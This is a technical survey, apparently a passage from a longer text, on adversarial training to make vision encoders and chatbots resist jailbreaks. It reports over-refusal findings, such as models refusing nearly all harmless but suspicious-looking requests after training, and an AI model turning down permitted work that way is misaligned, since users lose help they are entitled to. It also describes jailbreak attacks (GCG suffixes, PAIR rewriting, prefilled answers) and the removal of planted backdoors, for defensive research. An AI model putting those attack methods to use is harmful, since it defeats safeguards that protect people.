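A robust encoder trained for another purpose can also serve in a vision-language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a linear map to fit robust image classifiers to CLIP's vectors. The large classifiers, which had adversarial pretraining on web images and captions, kept much of CLIP's zero-shot ability. Medium-sized classifiers trained only on ImageNet were harder to fit.

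### The missing noise control

None of these studies reports the simplest control, running FARE with a random r in place of the PGD search. Dropping the search would remove most of the computation in training.

Noise will probably do badly here. The encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into 768 numbers, so its Jacobian J has rank at most 768. At the start of fine-tuning, the average of ‖Jr‖² over short random perturbations is therefore at most 768/150,528, or about half a per cent, of its value in the worst direction of the same L2 length. FARE's loss balances this term against the drift. If the term is tiny, the encoder can keep the loss low by hardly changing, which leaves it as easy to attack as before.

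Whether training on random noise would make FARE's encoder less sensitive to attacks remains untested. The closest experiments use noise for other purposes. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* fine-tunes whole vision-language models on images with Gaussian noise and reports fewer successful attacks. Against stronger, optimised perturbations, it adds a diffusion model to first turn the perturbation into something like Gaussian noise. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) adds noise only at test time, to detect attacks. Strong noise moves the vectors of attacked and unaltered images by different amounts in ordinary CLIP, but by similar amounts in FARE and ΔCLIP.

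## Adversarial training of chatbots in embedding and activation space

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making weapons. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks append a computer-generated string to the request, and others reword it, often with the help of a second language model. Developers could use adversarial training as a defence, by searching for prompts that jailbreak the model and training it to refuse them, but this search takes a long time.

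### Why searching for real prompts is slow

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so an attacker can't move it a small distance along a gradient. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The best-known search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on many candidates to see which works best.

An early defence called R2D2 trains on strings found by GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2. They replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the prompt's embeddings, which take ten forward and ten backward passes. A whole training run took 166 million passes with R2D2, compared with 0.23 million and 0.55 million with their two methods, CAT and CAPO.

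### Training towards refusal

Each training example for CAT (continuous adversarial training) has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The search looks for the perturbation r that maximises

ln p(h|x + r), with the L2 norm of r at most ε for each token.

Training then adjusts θ to minimise

−ln p(s|x + r) + ln p(h|x + r) − ln p(a|q),

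where q is an ordinary request and a is a good answer to it. The first two terms make refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and the last protects the model's usefulness. Since ln p(h|x + r) can fall without limit, Xhonneux and colleagues almost stop optimising each of the first two terms once it passes a cut-off. They set ε to between 5 and 10 per cent of the average length of the model's embeddings, and each of the ten steps follows the sign of the gradient.

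This search doesn't have VAT's zero-gradient problem, because the probability of one particular answer normally has a nonzero gradient at r = 0. The target also determines the sign of r, which is random in VAT.

CAT's training goal also differs from that of smoothing. A smoothing penalty extends the model's current behaviour at x to nearby inputs, so if the model already complies with a harmful request, the penalty would make it comply with similar ones. CAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests regardless of how it currently responds to them.

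CAPO does without the ordinary conversations. It compares the new model's odds of refusal under perturbation with the original model's odds on the unperturbed prompt:

G = ln [p(s|x + r) / p(h|x + r)] − ln [p₀(s|x) / p₀(h|x)],

where p₀ is the original model, and minimises (G − 1/(2β))². A smoothing penalty would be smallest at G = 0. With β = 0.25, this loss is smallest at G = 2, where the odds of refusal are about 7.4 times the original odds. Going beyond that raises the loss again, which limits how far the model drifts.

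None of the methods that train chatbots to refuse penalises every change in the output. Among methods for language models, SMART and ALUM penalise every output change caused by perturbing the embeddings, mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. A 2023 method by Kitada and Iyatomi does the same for perturbations to attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another.

### Resistance to real attacks

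Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on prompts made of real tokens. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 40 per cent of the time against a seven-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2 and 10 per cent of the time against a comparable model trained with CAT. It still succeeded often against two of the models trained with CAT. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, resisted every attack in the main comparison after training with CAPO, but the test used 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate of the attacks could be as high as about 7 per cent.

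Training a Gemma model with CAPO but without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the refusal examples alone don't explain the improvement. A one-step search for perturbations gave about as much robustness as a ten-step search, but had a slightly worse effect on usefulness.

This control doesn't show whether random perturbations would be enough, but a rough calculation suggests they wouldn't be. If a prompt has 50 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, and the log-probability is roughly linear in r, a typical random perturbation has only about 1/450 of the effect of the best one of the same length.

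### Perturbing hidden layers

A language model passes its embeddings through dozens of layers, each of which adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb this stream partway through the network, a method called latent adversarial training (LAT). Hidden layers represent more abstract concepts than the input does, so a perturbation there may trigger a harmful behaviour even when nobody knows a prompt that would.

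Their version uses PGD to find the perturbation that most raises the loss on the desired output, without targeting a harmful one, and trains the model to produce the desired output anyway. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot, they perturbed the fourth of 32 layers. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch, to keep it away from irrelevant parts of the activation space.

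Casper and colleagues included a control that the other studies lack, in which they trained models with random latent perturbations of the same norm. They measured performance on ordinary data, resistance to new attacks, and how well training removed backdoors they had planted.

On image classification, LAT gave the best results at every balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. On text classification, it beat random noise and embedding-space training only where the two goals were fairly evenly balanced. On text generation with Llama-2, LAT removed backdoors better than embedding-space training on one data set and worse on another. All three methods, including random noise, strengthened the backdoors in some runs. The evidence for searching for worst-case perturbations is therefore clear on images and much weaker on language. These experiments did not include jailbreaks.

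### Latent perturbations with a harmful target

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) introduced a targeted form of latent adversarial training, in which PGD searches for perturbations that move the model towards a harmful answer and away from a refusal. The method perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate L2 limit at each layer and a radius chosen by trial. It perturbs only the prompt tokens, because the search and the training use different answers.

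The model then learns to minimise

−ln p(s|x + r) − ln (1 − p(h|x + r)),

where r now stands for the perturbation of the hidden layers. The second term approaches zero once the harmful answer is improbable, so it can't fall without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the same form for CAT and found a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

Sheshadri and colleagues kept Llama-3 useful by adding a term to the training loss, the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on ordinary conversations. This term compares the two models on the same unperturbed input, so it limits how far the new model drifts from the original, as SMART's limit on updates does, but doesn't smooth the model.

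The table shows their results for Llama-3 with eight billion parameters. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker begins the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
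| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Score on a knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Training computation | – | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against GCG and against attacks that supply the start of the answer, but it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the perturbations lowered the success rates of all three attacks, but also lowered the knowledge test score by 2.6 points. Training with perturbations took nine times the computation of refusal training, whereas R2D2 took 6,558 times as much in the same study's experiments on Llama-2.

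Sheshadri and colleagues also tried perturbations that only pushed the model away from refusing. These worked about as well against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and attacks that supply the start of the model's answer. The researchers did not test random perturbations.

The success rates depend heavily on the AI judge used to classify answers as harmful. With a different judge, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0 per cent instead of 8.9 per cent. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

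### From embeddings to prompts people can type

As with FreeLB, the ball of permitted perturbations around an embedding is unlikely to contain any other token's embedding. When ε is 5 per cent of an embedding's length, two unrelated embeddings are typically about 28 times the ball's radius apart. Jailbreaks also add tokens, which perturbing existing embeddings cannot do. Similarly, Casper and colleagues point out that LAT trains on some hidden states that no real input produces.

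The main evidence that robustness carries over is therefore experimental. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation was calculated from only four models.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a much simpler model. The model's prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression problem, each a list of numbers with its correct output, followed by a new list whose output the model must predict. A matrix W turns each list into an embedding, and a simplified transformer makes the prediction. Training perturbs the embedding of every example by up to ε, while the attacker changes the original lists in the last M examples, each by up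 to ρ.

Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

A (1 + Mρ²/N²) Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + B,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained W, σ_min is the smallest of them, and A and B do not depend on ε. A larger radius in embedding space thus lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the original inputs.

In the simplest case of the formula for the trained model, inputs are one-dimensional with variance 1, W = 1 and there are many examples. The prediction is then the correct answer multiplied by 1/(1 + ε²), and the effect of tampering with the examples shrinks by the same factor. At ε = 3, an attack has a tenth of its former effect, but the model also predicts only a tenth of the correct answer. As ε grows, the model becomes more stable because its prediction approaches zero for every prompt.

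The theory is far from guaranteeing robustness for chatbots. It assumes an attacker who changes continuous numbers by a limited amount, whereas replacing a token is a discrete change. The proof also relies on minimising an upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself, and the singular values of W may change with ε. Still, the theory shows that robustness in embedding space can in principle carry over to the original inputs.

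The bound is smaller when the singular values of W are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore added to CAT a penalty on the variance of these values, and called the result ER-CAT. The table gives the success rate of GCG and the model's usefulness, measured as the share of comparisons it wins against an older OpenAI model after correcting for answer length.

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
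|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

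ER-CAT preserved much more of Vicuna's usefulness than CAT did, but less of Llama-3.1's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because the adversarial loss had a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. Changing the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser.

### Over-refusal

Both methods made every model in the table less useful, and Mistral lost most of its wins. A chatbot can become less useful through *over-refusal*, which means turning down harmless requests. A model could be perfectly robust by refusing every request, but it would be useless.

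Xhonneux and colleagues traced some over-refusal to the training data, in which harmful requests are mostly short commands, so a model can learn to refuse commands rather than harmful requests. The R2D2 model refused harmless commands but answered some harmful requests when the user asked politely, and their own models showed some of the same behaviour. Testers had missed the problem on common benchmarks because they left out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat, and R2D2 seldom refused without it. On 40 harmless commands with the chat formatting, the model trained with CAT refused far fewer than R2D2.

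*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. Qwen3-8B refused 53 per cent of them before LAT and 99 per cent after it. The training used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 ordinary ones.

The alternative from Merzouk and colleagues trains on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The model learns to disagree with each statement while latent perturbations push it to agree. The search for these perturbations takes 16 PGD steps at the embeddings and the same four layers that Sheshadri and colleagues used, with an L2 radius of 6. The training objective has no term to protect usefulness, so they stopped after 30 training steps, just before benchmark scores began to fall.

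On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak success rate to nearly zero, and the model refused 66 per cent of the suspicious-looking requests. That is far below LAT's 99 per cent at a similar level of robustness, but 13 percentage points above the original model.

They also tried reversing the correct answers, shuffling them, and using statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. All these versions eventually resisted direct harmful requests too, but their scores on a knowledge test fell sharply. A low attack success rate can therefore come from a damaged model as well as from a safer one.

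### Cheaper searches

LAT takes much less computation than searching for prompts, but most of that computation still goes to searching for perturbations. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation. They studied language models used as classifiers, such as a model that judges whether a film review is positive.

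He and colleagues made two changes. They froze the model and trained only a small low-rank correction to the hidden states near the end of the text. They also searched for the perturbation on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then applied it to the full model. They chose which neurons to keep by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. Together, the changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6 per cent on average.

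The saving cost some robustness. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews.

| Training method | GCG success | Computation per step (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750 |
| CAT | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | 2% | 167 |
| He and colleagues' method | 15% | 140 |

Their pruning experiments on the smaller Pythia-1.4B also bear on whether the direction of the perturbation matters. With their choice of neurons, GCG succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when the search used the complete model. When they removed the same number of neurons at random, GCG succeeded 95 per cent of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model (97 per cent). Searching with poor gradients therefore gave almost no protection against real token strings. The result suggests that random noise would also give little protection, although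 these perturbations were not random noise.

### LAT and other defences

Other defences change a model's activations without adversarial training. *Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to a hidden layer while the model runs, to move the model away from harmful behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compute this vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They adjust only the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request.

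They compared this method with LAT and several other defences on four models. LAT reached higher peak safety than their steering method on three of them. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but steering preserved much more usefulness. An operator can also change the strength of steering at any time, whereas LAT fixes the balance between safety and usefulness during training. LAT had about twice as much training data, so the comparison was uneven.

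The comparison also included *circuit breakers*, which train a model so that its internal representations of harmful content no longer resemble the original ones. This method scored worst on usefulness for most models because its answers were barely fluent. But Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to disrupt, so the score probably exaggerates the harm to ordinary users. Their other two usefulness measures tested knowledge and instruction-following. Neither directly measures over-refusal, the main weakness that Merzouk and colleagues found in LAT.
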